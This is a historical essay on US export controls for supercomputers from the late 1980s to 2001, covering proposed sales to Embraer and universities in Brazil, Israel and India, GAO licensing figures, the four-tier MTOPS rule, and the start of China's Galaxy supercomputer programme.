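IBM wanted to sell two vector processors to Embraer, an aircraft manufacturer in which the Brazilian government held 51 per cent of the voting shares. The processors worked on whole rows of numbers, as a Cray does, and attaching them to Embraer's existing IBM mainframe, a large general-purpose computer, would have raised it to supercomputer speed. The company profile *Empresa Brasileira de Aeronáutica S.A. (Embraer)* describes the deal as the purchase of an IBM 3090 mainframe, but the $400,000 price Milhollin gives fits an upgrade better. IBM's other customer was the University of São Paulo, which wanted a machine rated at 110 megaflops, just above the 100 that then defined a supercomputer.

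Embraer sold commuter planes to American airlines and also built military aircraft and missiles. Milhollin wrote that Embraer was using Orbita, a firm it partly owned, to turn Brazil's Sonda IV space launcher into a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In January 1988 Libyan buyers offered to pay Orbita's development costs in return for long-range missiles and the means to make them. Embraer also exchanged staff with CTA, the air force research centre next door. According to West German intelligence, CTA had enriched uranium almost to weapon grade.

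Brazil's ties with Iraq became the main argument against the sale. Iraq took about 40 per cent of Brazil's arms exports in the late 1980s. Milhollin wrote in *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?* (The New York Times, 1990) that a Brazilian team led by Hugo Piva, a retired general who had run CTA, had been in Iraq since at least the spring of 1989. The team, which he said included Embraer, was training Iraqis in rocket aerodynamics and flight testing. IBM said it had no evidence of any relationship between Embraer and Iraq.

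Four days after the article appeared, Iraq invaded Kuwait. IBM's answer looks weak in hindsight, because the company profile says a consortium including Embraer had agreed in 1988 to help Iraq develop satellite and missile technology. A few Embraer engineers, possibly former employees, were in Iraq at the time of the invasion, helping extend the range of its Scud missiles. Milhollin's fear that CTA would run nuclear calculations on Embraer's computer and share them with Iraq was much more speculative.

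The University of São Paulo posed the same problem as the institute in Bangalore, since its whole faculty would have had access to the machine. IPEN, a nuclear research group on the campus, had secretly built small centrifuges for enriching uranium and a laboratory-scale plant for extracting plutonium. But physicists there also had ordinary reasons to use computers, so nuclear physics on a university computer did not prove weapons work. Langer's *Generations of Scientists and Engineers* describes how Mario Schenberg, a particle physicist who had studied under Enrico Fermi, bought an IBM 305 for the university decades earlier.

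### Telling an aircraft from a missile

Supporters of the Embraer sale said American inspectors could prevent misuse. To do so, the inspectors would have had to recognise a missile calculation on a machine meant for designing aircraft.

An airflow program works with whatever shape and air speed the engineer enters, so the same program can handle a wing or a missile fin. A log of the computer's use would show which engineer ran which program and for how long. At Embraer, most entries would probably have shown someone running an airflow program, which the licence allowed.

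The inspector would have had to open the input data to find a missile simulation. The speed might reveal it, because the planes Embraer was building flew slower than sound and a ballistic missile flies several times faster. But a missile also passes through lower speeds on its way up, and an engineer could study a nose or a fin on its own. An inspector who visited a few times a year would have had to notice such a simulation among thousands of legitimate jobs.

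Brazil already had one IBM supercomputer under a security plan, and Milhollin thought it was easy to audit. He wrote in the Wisconsin Academy Review that, like India's weather Cray, it had a single user and a single purpose, in this case oil exploration. It received only seismic data, recordings of vibrations reflected from rock layers, so any other kind of data would have stood out.

Milhollin also objected that several inspections a year would soon cost American taxpayers more than IBM's profit on a $400,000 sale. The arithmetic seems right, but the comparison leaves out the State Department's reason for supporting the sale, which by Milhollin's own account was to win favour in developing countries.

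### How the Brazilian sales ended

Tech Monitor reported that Robert Kasten, an American senator, said he would try to block the sale of an IBM machine to Embraer, and that the Pentagon and the arms control agency also opposed it. President Bush approved the sale. The White House announced licences for Brazil, India and China in December 1990 without naming the buyers, but IT Jungle (2006), a computer trade publication, quotes a New Scientist report that the IBM machine was among the exports licensed. Bush had overridden objections from the arms control agency, the Department of Energy and Congress.

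According to the company profile, Brazil then refused to give Washington the promise it wanted, that nobody would use the computer for military purposes or transfer it to another country, and the sale fell through. The profile dates the attempted purchase to 1990 and lists a New York Times article from April 1991 headlined "A Standoff with Brazil Over Sale of a Computer", so the argument probably continued for months after Bush's decision.

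India had rejected some American conditions as infringements of its sovereignty, and Brazil may have felt the same way. The promise was also impractical for Embraer, which built trainers and patrol aircraft for the air force and was developing the AM-X fighter with two Italian companies. The condition would have suited a weather office, but it barred Embraer from using the computer for any of this military work, which was a large part of its business.

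Embraer could not easily buy from Japan instead, because Washington and Tokyo reached a consultation agreement in June 1991. The White House (1991) said the two governments hoped to bring in several European countries with emerging supercomputer makers.

The lost processors do not seem to have done Embraer lasting harm. The company went bankrupt in 1994, but the company profile attributes this to the recession that followed the Gulf War. Its regional jet, conceived in 1989, did not fly until August 1995, a delay the Financial Times attributed to "organizational sluggishness". The jet then helped make Embraer the world's fourth-largest manufacturer of civil aircraft. Faster airflow calculations might have saved the designers some time, but none of these accounts describes computing as the main obstacle.

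It is unclear whether the University of São Paulo ever received its machine. The dispute over its security plan would have ended soon anyway, because the threshold rose to 195 MTOPS in June 1991 and a 110-megaflops computer no longer counted as a supercomputer. Washington's view of Brazil was also changing, and in October 1993 it removed Brazil, Argentina, Chile and South Africa from the Special Country List of proliferation risks. Brazil joined Western Europe and Japan in the least restricted group for computer exports before the end of the decade, according to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

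### Brazil's market reserve

Brazil was keeping out small American computers while the United States was deciding which large ones Brazil could buy. The dissertation *The Brazilian Microcomputer Industry* dates this policy, known as the market reserve, from 1977 to 1992. The government practically ruled out imports and foreign investment for a wide range of computer products so that Brazilian companies could learn to make them. India, Japan and several other countries also protected young computer industries, but Brazil's policy covered more products and was more hostile to foreign firms. Brazil's policy relied mainly on private companies, whereas government laboratories built India's parallel computers.

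The reserve did not cover the whole market. In the mid-1980s the American companies IBM and Burroughs still dominated the production and sale of medium and large computers in Brazil, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *THE US AND BRAZIL*. IBM's Brazilian branch was the company's largest overseas branch and Brazil's fifth-largest exporter of manufactured goods. Embraer was therefore seeking an upgrade from IBM, whose larger machines Brazil had never tried to replace.

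The policy worked by one measure, as Brazilian firms held more than half of a computer market worth $2.7 billion. Langer ranks the country among the world's major makers of microcomputers. In *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, Beck credits the government with persuading Brazilian banks and industrial groups to invest, building local technical skill and limiting the multinationals' influence for more than a decade.

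Brazilian customers paid heavily for this. In the mid-1980s critics complained that local copies of foreign hardware cost two to three times as much as the originals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel* later put the price of a personal computer at four to five times the American level, and smugglers did a large trade.

The United States treated the reserve as an unfair trade practice. President Reagan opened an investigation in September 1985, and in November 1987 the White House (1987) announced that he intended to raise tariffs on Brazilian goods and ban imports of some Brazilian computer products. A month earlier, his government had agreed to sell India the weather Cray. American trade officials were pressing Brazil to buy more American computers at the same time as security officials were worried about selling it the fastest ones.

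Brazil complained that the measures broke world trade rules, in a letter reproduced in GATT's *United States* (1987). The next month it passed a law easing some restrictions on software imports but kept its limits on small computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Keep Computer Import Limits--Brazil*. Embraer, which depended on foreign sales, said even the threat of sanctions had cost it orders. Washington then postponed the sanctions to see how Brazil applied the new law, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Postpones Curbs on Trade With Brazil* reported.

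The reserve survived American pressure at first, but Seward, in a study of the policy's decline, argues that the dispute made even its supporters reconsider which parts were worth keeping. In 1990 the government allowed IBM to take 40 per cent of a new personal computer company, with the Brazilian firm SID Informatica holding the rest. Tech Monitor contrasted this with 1977, when IBM closed its Indian subsidiary rather than accept majority local ownership. A 1991 law replaced protection with tax incentives for local manufacturing and research. In October 1992 Brazil opened the market and cut tariffs to 35 per cent, from as much as 70 per cent on some products.

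Brazil had more than 60 computer hardware firms in the early 1990s, but most could not survive independently once foreign companies could compete freely. Many moved into specialised products or services, and the share of locally made parts fell sharply. India's PARAM also struggled when Cray returned in 1996, but C-DAC had public institutions as customers and government money for its next machine. The Brazilian firms had to sell to ordinary buyers, who could get cheaper computers elsewhere.

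### Israel's universities

Israel was a close American partner, but it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. Cray wanted to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, a technical university. According to the Technion's brochure, the machine would do in one month what then took eight years. A Pentagon-sponsored study had found in 1987 that the Technion was helping to design the part of an Israeli missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. Hebrew University, the Weizmann Institute and the state arms maker Israeli Military Industries also wanted supercomputers.

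The study gave the opponents unusually specific evidence by reporting that scientists at the Soreq nuclear laboratory, where Hebrew University physicists worked, were developing programs for hydrogen bombs but could not yet carry out the calculations. Milhollin added a case that a congressional investigation had uncovered in October 1988. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had refused access to two Israelis, so they used a sympathetic technician's telephone line to reach one of its Crays from a garage. They finished work on a design for detonating a nuclear weapon before leaving the United States. If that account is accurate, some Israeli weapon designers wanted to use a Cray badly enough to get around a refusal of access.

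The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* says that in 1989 Washington refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion because of the university's missile research. The Technion did not get the computer, but Milhollin, who directed the project, still described the sale as pending in April 1990. Cray may have appealed or applied again, or officials may have voted against the sale without closing the case.

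In November 1994 the United States approved a Cray rated at 5,225 MTOPS for the Inter-University Computation Center at Tel Aviv University. The centre's network linked Israel's main universities, including the Technion, Hebrew University and the Weizmann Institute. The computer cost about $2 million, a fifth of the price of the machine Cray built for Bangalore, and its peak speed was more than twenty times as high. Washington also approved seven smaller computers, one of them for the Technion, and an IBM machine rated at 6,796 MTOPS for Tel Aviv University.

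The agencies had argued for months. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms control agency voted against the Cray, and Commerce and State voted for it. At the next level of review, Energy switched to supporting the Cray but opposed the smaller machines, reasoning that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to get caught using a small computer in their own building. The National Security Council made the final decision.

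The Energy Department's reasoning undercuts the earlier focus on the fastest machines. The seven smaller computers were rated between 1,071 and 1,421 MTOPS, at least four times the peak speed of the weather Cray, but they fell below the supercomputer threshold. That threshold was by then 1,500 MTOPS, after a 1993 proposal to raise it to 2,000. One of these smaller computers could have been fast enough for a weapon designer and also more private.

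Cray's staff would have access to the large machine at all times, but would not watch it constantly and could not switch it off if someone misused it. Technical committees would oversee whether Israel kept its promises. Cray said the US government would know about any large, suspicious calculation and could ask the Israeli government for a copy. It also argued that a weapon designer would not want to put secret data on an open network.

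One American official called the conditions "just a fig leaf" because skilled scientists could evade them. The licence allowed Israel to design aircraft on the Cray, and the official doubted that any expert could distinguish those calculations from missile work well enough to support a diplomatic protest. Washington would have needed evidence that held up against a friendly government's denials. Washington approved the sale even though the objection that had delayed Embraer's vector processors in 1990 also applied to this far faster computer in Tel Aviv.

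The last Israeli case shows how much approval depended on the threshold. Cray applied to sell a computer rated at 2,625 MTOPS to Israel's Ministry of Defense for codebreaking at a secret site, and the Pentagon provided money for the purchase. The agencies' experts voted against the sale in October 1995 because Americans could not visit the site. The machine would have gone "into a black hole", according to a Cray official quoted in the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. Washington then raised the supercomputer threshold to 7,000 MTOPS, so the sale no longer needed a security plan, and officials approved it even though the site was still secret.

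Being an ally probably helped Israel get its computers, especially the codebreaking machine, but the passage of time seems to have mattered at least as much. The Technion had earlier failed to get a Cray despite the alliance, and by then India was also getting faster computers, including an IBM supercomputer for Bangalore in 1994. American officials also worried about the precedent, and critics asked how Washington could approve the Tel Aviv Cray and then refuse India, China or Pakistan.

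### What happened to 27,567 applications

Supercomputers were a tiny part of American export licensing. Between fiscal years 1985 and 1992 the United States issued about 55,000 licences for nuclear-related dual-use goods going to the 36 countries on the Special Country List. Computers accounted for 86 per cent of them, according to GAO, which also published the outcome of every application for eight of these countries from 1988 to 1992:

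| Country | Applications | Approved | Denied | Returned, pending or cancelled | Approved for suspected weapons-related buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2,644 | 92.0% | 0.2% | 7.8% | 78% |
| Brazil | 7,476 | 93.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 80% |
| India | 3,978 | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.6% | 64% |
| Iran | 721 | 50.8% | 11.9% | 37.3% | 24% |
| Iraq (to 2 August 1990) | 410 | 61.7% | 4.9% | 33.4% | 35% |
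| Israel | 6,603 | 89.8% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 82% |
| Pakistan | 808 | 80.4% | 3.3% | 16.2% | 33% |
| South Africa | 4,927 | 89.3% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 84% |
| All eight | 27,567 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 76% |

The last column covers organisations that American officials suspected of developing nuclear explosives or the material for them.

Buyers in all of these countries except Iran and Iraq could usually get an American computer, but most of the computers were ordinary. GAO estimated that if the relaxed rules of 1994 had applied in fiscal year 1992, exporters would have filed 88 per cent fewer licence applications for computers for the listed countries. An application for an ordinary office computer counts the same as one for a Cray, so the US government could have refused every supercomputer India asked for without noticeably changing India's approval rate of 76.7 per cent.

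Few applications went through the long interagency arguments that held up the Crays. For all the listed countries, Commerce decided about half of roughly 34,300 applications without consulting Energy. Energy sent only about 1,300, or 4 per cent of the total, on to the interagency subgroup. Checks after delivery were rarer still, with officials making 38 across the eight countries in fiscal years 1991 and 1992. The guards and gatekeepers around the weather Cray in New Delhi were therefore highly unusual.

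Officials approved 1,508 licences even for organisations suspected of weapons-related work. Some covered "numerous high-speed computers" for a military buyer involved in designing nuclear weapons, in a country GAO does not name. GAO had no evidence that anyone had used these exports in a weapons programme. Officials did some screening, refusing 52 computer applications from 18 suspected organisations over the same five years, but a weapons laboratory that could not get a Cray could often buy a slower computer.

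India did worse than Brazil or Israel, and the main difference was in applications left without a decision. Washington denied 69 Indian applications, while another 859 were returned, pending or cancelled. India accounted for 14 per cent of the eight countries' applications but 27 per cent of those without a decision. If all 859 were disguised refusals, Washington turned down 23 per cent of India's applications rather than 1.7 per cent.

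The true figure is probably in between. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Commerce returned all of Iraq's pending applications without action, in effect refusing them. But an exporter might also cancel an application because the customer changed its mind, and an application filed shortly before the count ended would still be pending. GAO's totals do not separate these cases, so they are consistent with widespread denial by delay in India but cannot prove it.

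Leaving out weapons-related buyers raises India's approval rate only to about 78 per cent, still below the 82 per cent for Israeli organisations that were under suspicion, so those buyers do not explain India's lower rate. Concern that technology would reach the Soviet Union through India may account for some of the gap. Pakistan, which was also pursuing a bomb but was a US ally against the Soviets in Afghanistan, had a slightly higher overall approval rate than India.

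An approval did not always lead to a delivery, either. Bush approved a licence for Embraer, but Brazil turned down the conditions and the sale collapsed. If Commerce issued that licence, it is still one of Brazil's 6,966 approvals. The figures also leave out sales that manufacturers never applied for because they expected a refusal or a long wait.

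## The four-tier computer rule of 1996 to 2001

In January 1996 the United States sorted every country into four tiers and set a limit on computing power for each tier. American companies could ship computers below the limit without applying for a licence. India's weather Cray and the machine that never reached Bangalore would both have been well below the limit. Each had a peak speed of a little over 200 megaflops, and the strictest limit for Indian buyers was now 2,000 MTOPS, or very roughly 2,000 megaflops.

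President Clinton announced the four-tier rule in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration, which issued licences for the Commerce Department, set out the details in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau also deleted the word "supercomputer" from its regulations.

### How MTOPS worked

A computer's rating in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, combined the theoretical speeds of all its processors. Figures that chip makers gave GAO in 1999 show how the sum worked. A computer with one 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon had a rating of 1,283 MTOPS. Each further processor added about 1,100, so a computer with eight came to:

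1,283 + 7 × 1,100 = 8,983 MTOPS.

The eight-processor machine therefore had seven times the rating of the single processor, however well or badly a program divided among the eight.

The rating depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and left out how quickly the processors could fetch data from memory or exchange it with one another. According to GAO, specialists the Pentagon convened in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

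An ordinary 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II was rated at 408 MTOPS, twice the threshold that had defined a supercomputer five years earlier.

### The tiers and their limits

| Tier | Countries | When a seller needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Brazil, South Korea, South Africa and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
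| 3 | 50, including India, Pakistan, China, Russia and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with refusal the normal answer |

According to GAO, officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its past licensing record. Good relations were evidently not enough to keep a country out of tier 3, since Israel was in it.

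The change was large for India. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example that a company could now ship a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian user in India without a licence. That is more than twenty times the peak speed of the Cray that American officials had argued over for two years. Civilian buyers still needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, but the bureau said it would generally approve one. It would judge military buyers case by case.

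The bureau also published a list of 36 safeguards it could attach to a licence. Guards could stop a program while it was running and inspect its output. Users could write and test programs in a "development mode", but before running one at full power they needed the guards and the supplier's staff to certify that it served an approved purpose. After that, nobody could alter the program without fresh approval. A university would have to set up a panel with an expert from each department to review every request for computer time.

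The panel was a sensible answer to the old objection that an outside auditor could not tell an aircraft calculation from a missile calculation, since a specialist in the same field might be able to. But the panel would have consisted largely of the users' colleagues, and the bureau would have relied on them to report one another.

Few sales required an individual licence under the new rule. GAO found that licences issued for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of these computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 of them to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

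In fiscal year 1997 exporters filed 125 licence applications, of which Commerce approved 42 and denied 6. The other 77, or 62 per cent, were withdrawn, compared with 14 per cent two years earlier. Some exporters had probably discovered that they no longer needed a licence, so the increase is not good evidence that Commerce was using delay to deny applications.

### IBM's upgrades in Bangalore

Under the new rule, the seller had to decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian or military, which could be hard. The Indian Institute of Science, for example, was a university that also did missile research.

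Milhollin described the history of the institute's IBM computer in The Washington Post in June 1998. The computer performed 1.4 billion operations a second when IBM installed it in 1994. IBM raised this to 3.2 billion in March 1997 and to 5.8 billion that June. Commerce had licensed the original installation, but IBM made both upgrades without a licence.

If those figures are close to MTOPS ratings, the machine began at about 1,400, just under the 1,500 that defined a supercomputer for most of 1994. The first upgrade took it past 2,000, and the second left it below 7,000. A company could not use the licence exemption to send parts that it knew would push a computer over the limit, so the rule applied to the speed after each upgrade. Both times, that speed fell in the range where a military or missile buyer needed a licence and a civilian buyer did not. Whether IBM broke the rule therefore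 depended entirely on which kind of buyer the institute was.

Milhollin called the upgrades an apparent violation. He noted that the British government listed the institute among the organisations that acquired goods for India's missile programmes. IBM's spokesman replied that the company had "no indication" that the machine had been used for anything but university research. That does not fully answer the charge, because the rule excluded military and missile users as well as uses. But it excluded only "known" ones, and the institute also taught students and did much civilian science.

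Milhollin was probably right that IBM should have applied for a licence. Commerce had licensed the supercomputer that Digital Equipment shipped to the same institute in 1996, which suggests that someone thought a licence necessary and that IBM would have received one. The Customs Service began investigating the upgrades that June.

The case also exposed a wider weakness. Manufacturers were designing computers that owners could speed up by adding processor boards, sometimes without switching the machine off. A buyer could import a computer rated below 2,000 MTOPS and later raise it to 5,000 or 6,000. American agencies reported no case to GAO of a country of concern secretly doing this. IBM itself did the upgrade in Bangalore, and Milhollin could report the dates and speeds.

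### Sales to Russia and the law of 1997

A worse failure came in Russia, where a nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. In July 1998, IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified at a Senate hearing that September that the rules had been clear and the seller had broken them. The hearing record is the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

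Reinsch had a point, since a nuclear weapons laboratory is clearly a military buyer. But officials and computer companies also told GAO that sellers often lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones, especially in China. Some of that information came from intelligence only the government had.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act of November 1997. Before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, a company now had to notify Commerce, which passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments. If any agency objected within ten days, the notice became a licence application; otherwise the company could ship on the eleventh day. Congress also required officials to visit every such computer after delivery and the President to justify any increase in the limits.

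The ten-day deadline removed the main cause of the Bangalore failure, because silence now counted as consent. If an agency objected, however, the sale went back to the slower application process. Reinsch told the senators that agencies were objecting to about 15 or 16 per cent of notices. Commerce returned most of the resulting applications because it lacked the information to process them, and many companies did not try again. Reinsch could not say whether they had found the procedure too much trouble or had lost the sale anyway.

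GAO later counted the computer exports allowed between November 1997 and August 1999. The last two columns cover computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that needed a licence. GAO took the licence requirement as a sign that the buyer or the use might be sensitive.

| Country | Computers approved | Approved under such a licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,924 | 48 | 2.5% |
| Russia | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
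| Israel | 458 | 4 | 0.9% |
| India | 113 | 79 | 69.9% |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | – |
| All tier 3 countries | 4,092 | 141 | 3.4% |

India accounted for less than 3 per cent of the approvals but 56 per cent of these licences. Officials evidently still treated Indian buyers with unusual suspicion, even though India was formally in the same tier as China. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 fell within the period and must explain part of the difference. China's low share is not very reassuring, because an unrecognised military buyer would have counted as civilian. Commerce called GAO's use of the figures misleading. The figures also leave out applications that officials refused or returned, so they cannot show how many sales India lost.

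### Visits after delivery

During the visits, officials could check whether a computer was where the buyer had said it would be, but they seldom learned what it was doing. Experts from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide a computer's real work, and that the visiting officials still had no special training in computers. A proper check would have required specialists to examine the data inside the machine, which was expensive and intrusive.

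Some governments also limited access. China did not agree to visits until June 1998. Britain, France and Germany carried out their own checks and sent Washington the results.

By September 1998 officials had made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries, and Reinsch said all but one had gone well. He thought the visits were useful but objected to having to inspect every machine, even one that a trusted manufacturer had repaired two weeks earlier. Twenty visits could cost $30,000 or $40,000. He would have preferred to concentrate on doubtful buyers, which seems a better use of a small staff.

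Commerce did little to enforce the stricter safeguards. Its officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded the safeguards as the exporter's responsibility. Ten years earlier, by contrast, guards and a gatekeeper had protected a single weather computer in New Delhi.

### Sanctions after the nuclear tests

India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and American law then barred companies from selling it goods and technology on Commerce's control list. The same ban applied to Pakistan after its tests later that month. Milhollin reported in The Washington Post that the White House was still deciding whether the ban covered all controlled exports to both countries, exempted private companies, or applied only to nuclear and missile goods. He favoured the complete ban, arguing that only 1 per cent of American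 sales to India needed a licence. Exporters were lobbying to limit the sanctions to nuclear goods and to keep servicing equipment already in India, including the institute's computers.

On the day Clinton announced the sanctions, the Massachusetts company Viewlogic shipped circuit-board design software to Bharat Dynamics, which assembled India's Prithvi and Agni missiles. The Commerce Department had approved the sale.

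In November 1998 Commerce added many Indian nuclear, space and defence organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that might divert American goods to weapons programmes. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed organisation even with items that others in the same country can buy freely. For Indian laboratories the list mattered more than the tier, because a listed laboratory could not easily import a 5,000-MTOPS computer that a bank in Bombay could import with little trouble.

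President George W. Bush waived the sanctions in September 2001, but some Indian organisations stayed on the list much longer. The United States removed several space and defence bodies, including Bharat Dynamics, in 2011, but kept the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre on the list until January 2025. In 2018, it moved India into the group of close partners that can receive many controlled goods without individual licences. India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was reclassified more because of its relations with the United States than because of any change in its nuclear status.

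### The Stanford study and its critics

The case for relaxing the limits in 1996 came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a study by Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. They also found that many American military programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or above 10,000. Those two figures match the civilian limit for tier 3 (7,000) and the limit for tier 2 (10,000).

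The team reasoned that a computer becomes harder to track as it gets smaller and cheaper, sells in larger numbers, passes through dealers and needs less help from its maker. Owners start replacing a model about two years after it goes on sale, and the manufacturer may not know where the old machines go. The government could keep tracking them, but the team thought this would cost too much.

GAO accepted the general trend but found no data behind the specific numbers. The team had not estimated how many computers were leaking to countries of concern or what it would cost to stop the leaks. Sales could become too numerous to track at anywhere from 200 machines to several thousand. At the hearing, Senator Thad Cochran asked whether computers might then be "uncontrollable" merely because nobody wanted to pay for controls. A GAO official agreed that one could read the definition that way.

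GAO also criticised the government for never asking what India, China or Russia would do with faster computers. The contract had required the Stanford team to study this, but the lead author said the government had not collected the necessary information. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had some information on nuclear weapons uses, but nobody used it. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study had found that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, except to say that they had wanted to be cautious.

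The sharpest disagreement was over foreign availability. Under the law, comparable foreign goods counted as available only if buyers could get enough of them, without restriction, to make the controls ineffective. GAO found that, by this test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not available to tier 3 countries. American companies dominated the market and competed mainly with one another. Their only global rivals were three Japanese manufacturers, which were subject to Japan's own export controls. One German company had made a few sales to tier 3 countries, also under national controls. American exporters could not name any sale they had lost to a foreign supplier in those countries.

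Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO had probably answered its question correctly but had asked the wrong one. He said a weapons programme needed perhaps ten computers, which could be second-hand American ones, rather than a foreign industry that could compete with IBM. His staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering machines, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. German and British officials had told GAO that they did not enforce American limits on reselling such computers.

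GAO was right about the law, and its finding shows that the United States and its allies still controlled the supply of new machines in 1998. Reinsch was more convincing about what a determined laboratory could obtain, but his argument applied better to small numbers of computers than to a country that wanted to equip many institutions, with spare parts and a manufacturer's support. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also made a fair criticism of Commerce and the industry, that American exports of computers and parts were helping to create foreign availability.

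Reinsch also said the four-tier plan had been the Pentagon's proposal, although the department had voted to refuse most of the disputed applications a few years earlier. By his account, the military had come to depend on commercial computers but accounted for less than a tenth of the manufacturers' business. Exports paid for the research that produced the next generation of computers, so Defense officials wanted the companies to sell abroad.

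### Why the limits kept rising

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 | 85,000 |

Clinton raised the civilian limit for tier 3 to 20,000 MTOPS in February 2000. Under the 2001 rule, exports to weapons programmes and some military buyers still needed a licence below the limit.

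Processors were improving so quickly that any fixed limit soon covered ordinary office equipment. By October 1999 a Motorola G4 chip was rated at 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130, both above the tier 3 military limit, which stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. A computer with eight Intel processors, rated at 8,983, exceeded the civilian limit of 7,000 that applied until July 1999. The United States barely controlled the chips themselves. Companies could export processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and faster ones to some other tier 3 countries.

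Officials responded by setting each new limit just above the next generation of ordinary machines, so the limits were bound to last only a year or so. They expected a computer with eight 750-megahertz Pentiums to reach 12,251 MTOPS in mid-2000, so they chose a limit of 12,300. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, and chose 28,000.

GAO doubted that eight-processor machines were so common. Manufacturers had introduced the Intel version only in the summer of 1999, and an industry forecast put sales of eight-processor systems in 2000 below 200,000, mostly to the United States and its allies. Owners who wanted to add processors had to go back to the manufacturer. GAO asked Commerce to define "widely available", which no regulation did, and Commerce replied that it was a matter of judgment.

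The 1997 law required the President to report to Congress on every significant military use of the newly decontrolled computers and the effect on national security. According to GAO, the Stanford team had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's August 2000 report covered only 22. The report argued mainly that most countries lacked the experience to use such machines for weapons and that the United States needed a strong computer industry.

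By December 2000 GAO had itself concluded that the controls did not work. Engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, using parts anyone could buy, and a limit on single machines could not prevent this. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, and noted that another Indian facility, on the Entity List, was advertising a design based on linked workstations. Experts at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, cautioned that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. India had faced that problem with its parallel computers since the late 1980s and had trained many people to deal with it.

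Clinton announced his last change on 10 January 2001, three weeks after GAO's report. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited clusters of personal computers as a reason for the new limit of 85,000 MTOPS. If the 1995 civilian limit had doubled every 18 months, the pace Reinsch gave for computer chips, it would have reached about 79,000 MTOPS by then.

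The bureau merged tier 2 into tier 1 because it judged that tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat. Brazil had already moved to tier 1 in July 1999, while India and China stayed in tier 3. The bureau also raised the threshold for advance notice to 85,000 MTOPS from March 2001. Any computer above that level needed a licence anyway, so the notice that Congress had required in 1997 no longer applied to any sale.

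## China's supercomputers under export controls

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's fastest supercomputer, and in 2016 another Chinese machine took first place in the world ranking with Chinese processors. People who argue that export denials backfire often cite this case, but Chinese engineers had been developing those processors for years, in a supercomputer programme that dated from the 1970s.

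### The Galaxy machine of 1983

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, completed China's first supercomputer, the Galaxy (YH-1), in December 1983. *The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China* (Si and Feng, 2021) uses the university's archives to show that the main motive was nuclear weapons. Designers were working on smaller hydrogen bombs and a neutron bomb, and China's existing computers were too slow for the calculations.

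Ci Yungui, who headed the university's computer institute, drafted a proposal in 1972, but the politics of the Cultural Revolution delayed it. Deng Xiaoping gave the university the job in March 1978, and officials budgeted 200 million yuan over about six years. That was roughly $120 million at the official exchange rate, six times what India later gave C-DAC for its first PARAM.

Ci's team had almost finished a design based on two older American machines when a former student obtained advertising brochures for the Cray-1. The team then found the Cray's hardware manual in a Chinese Academy of Sciences reference office. The manual described how the machine worked but not how Cray had built it. Ci dropped eight months of work and started again from the Cray's general design.

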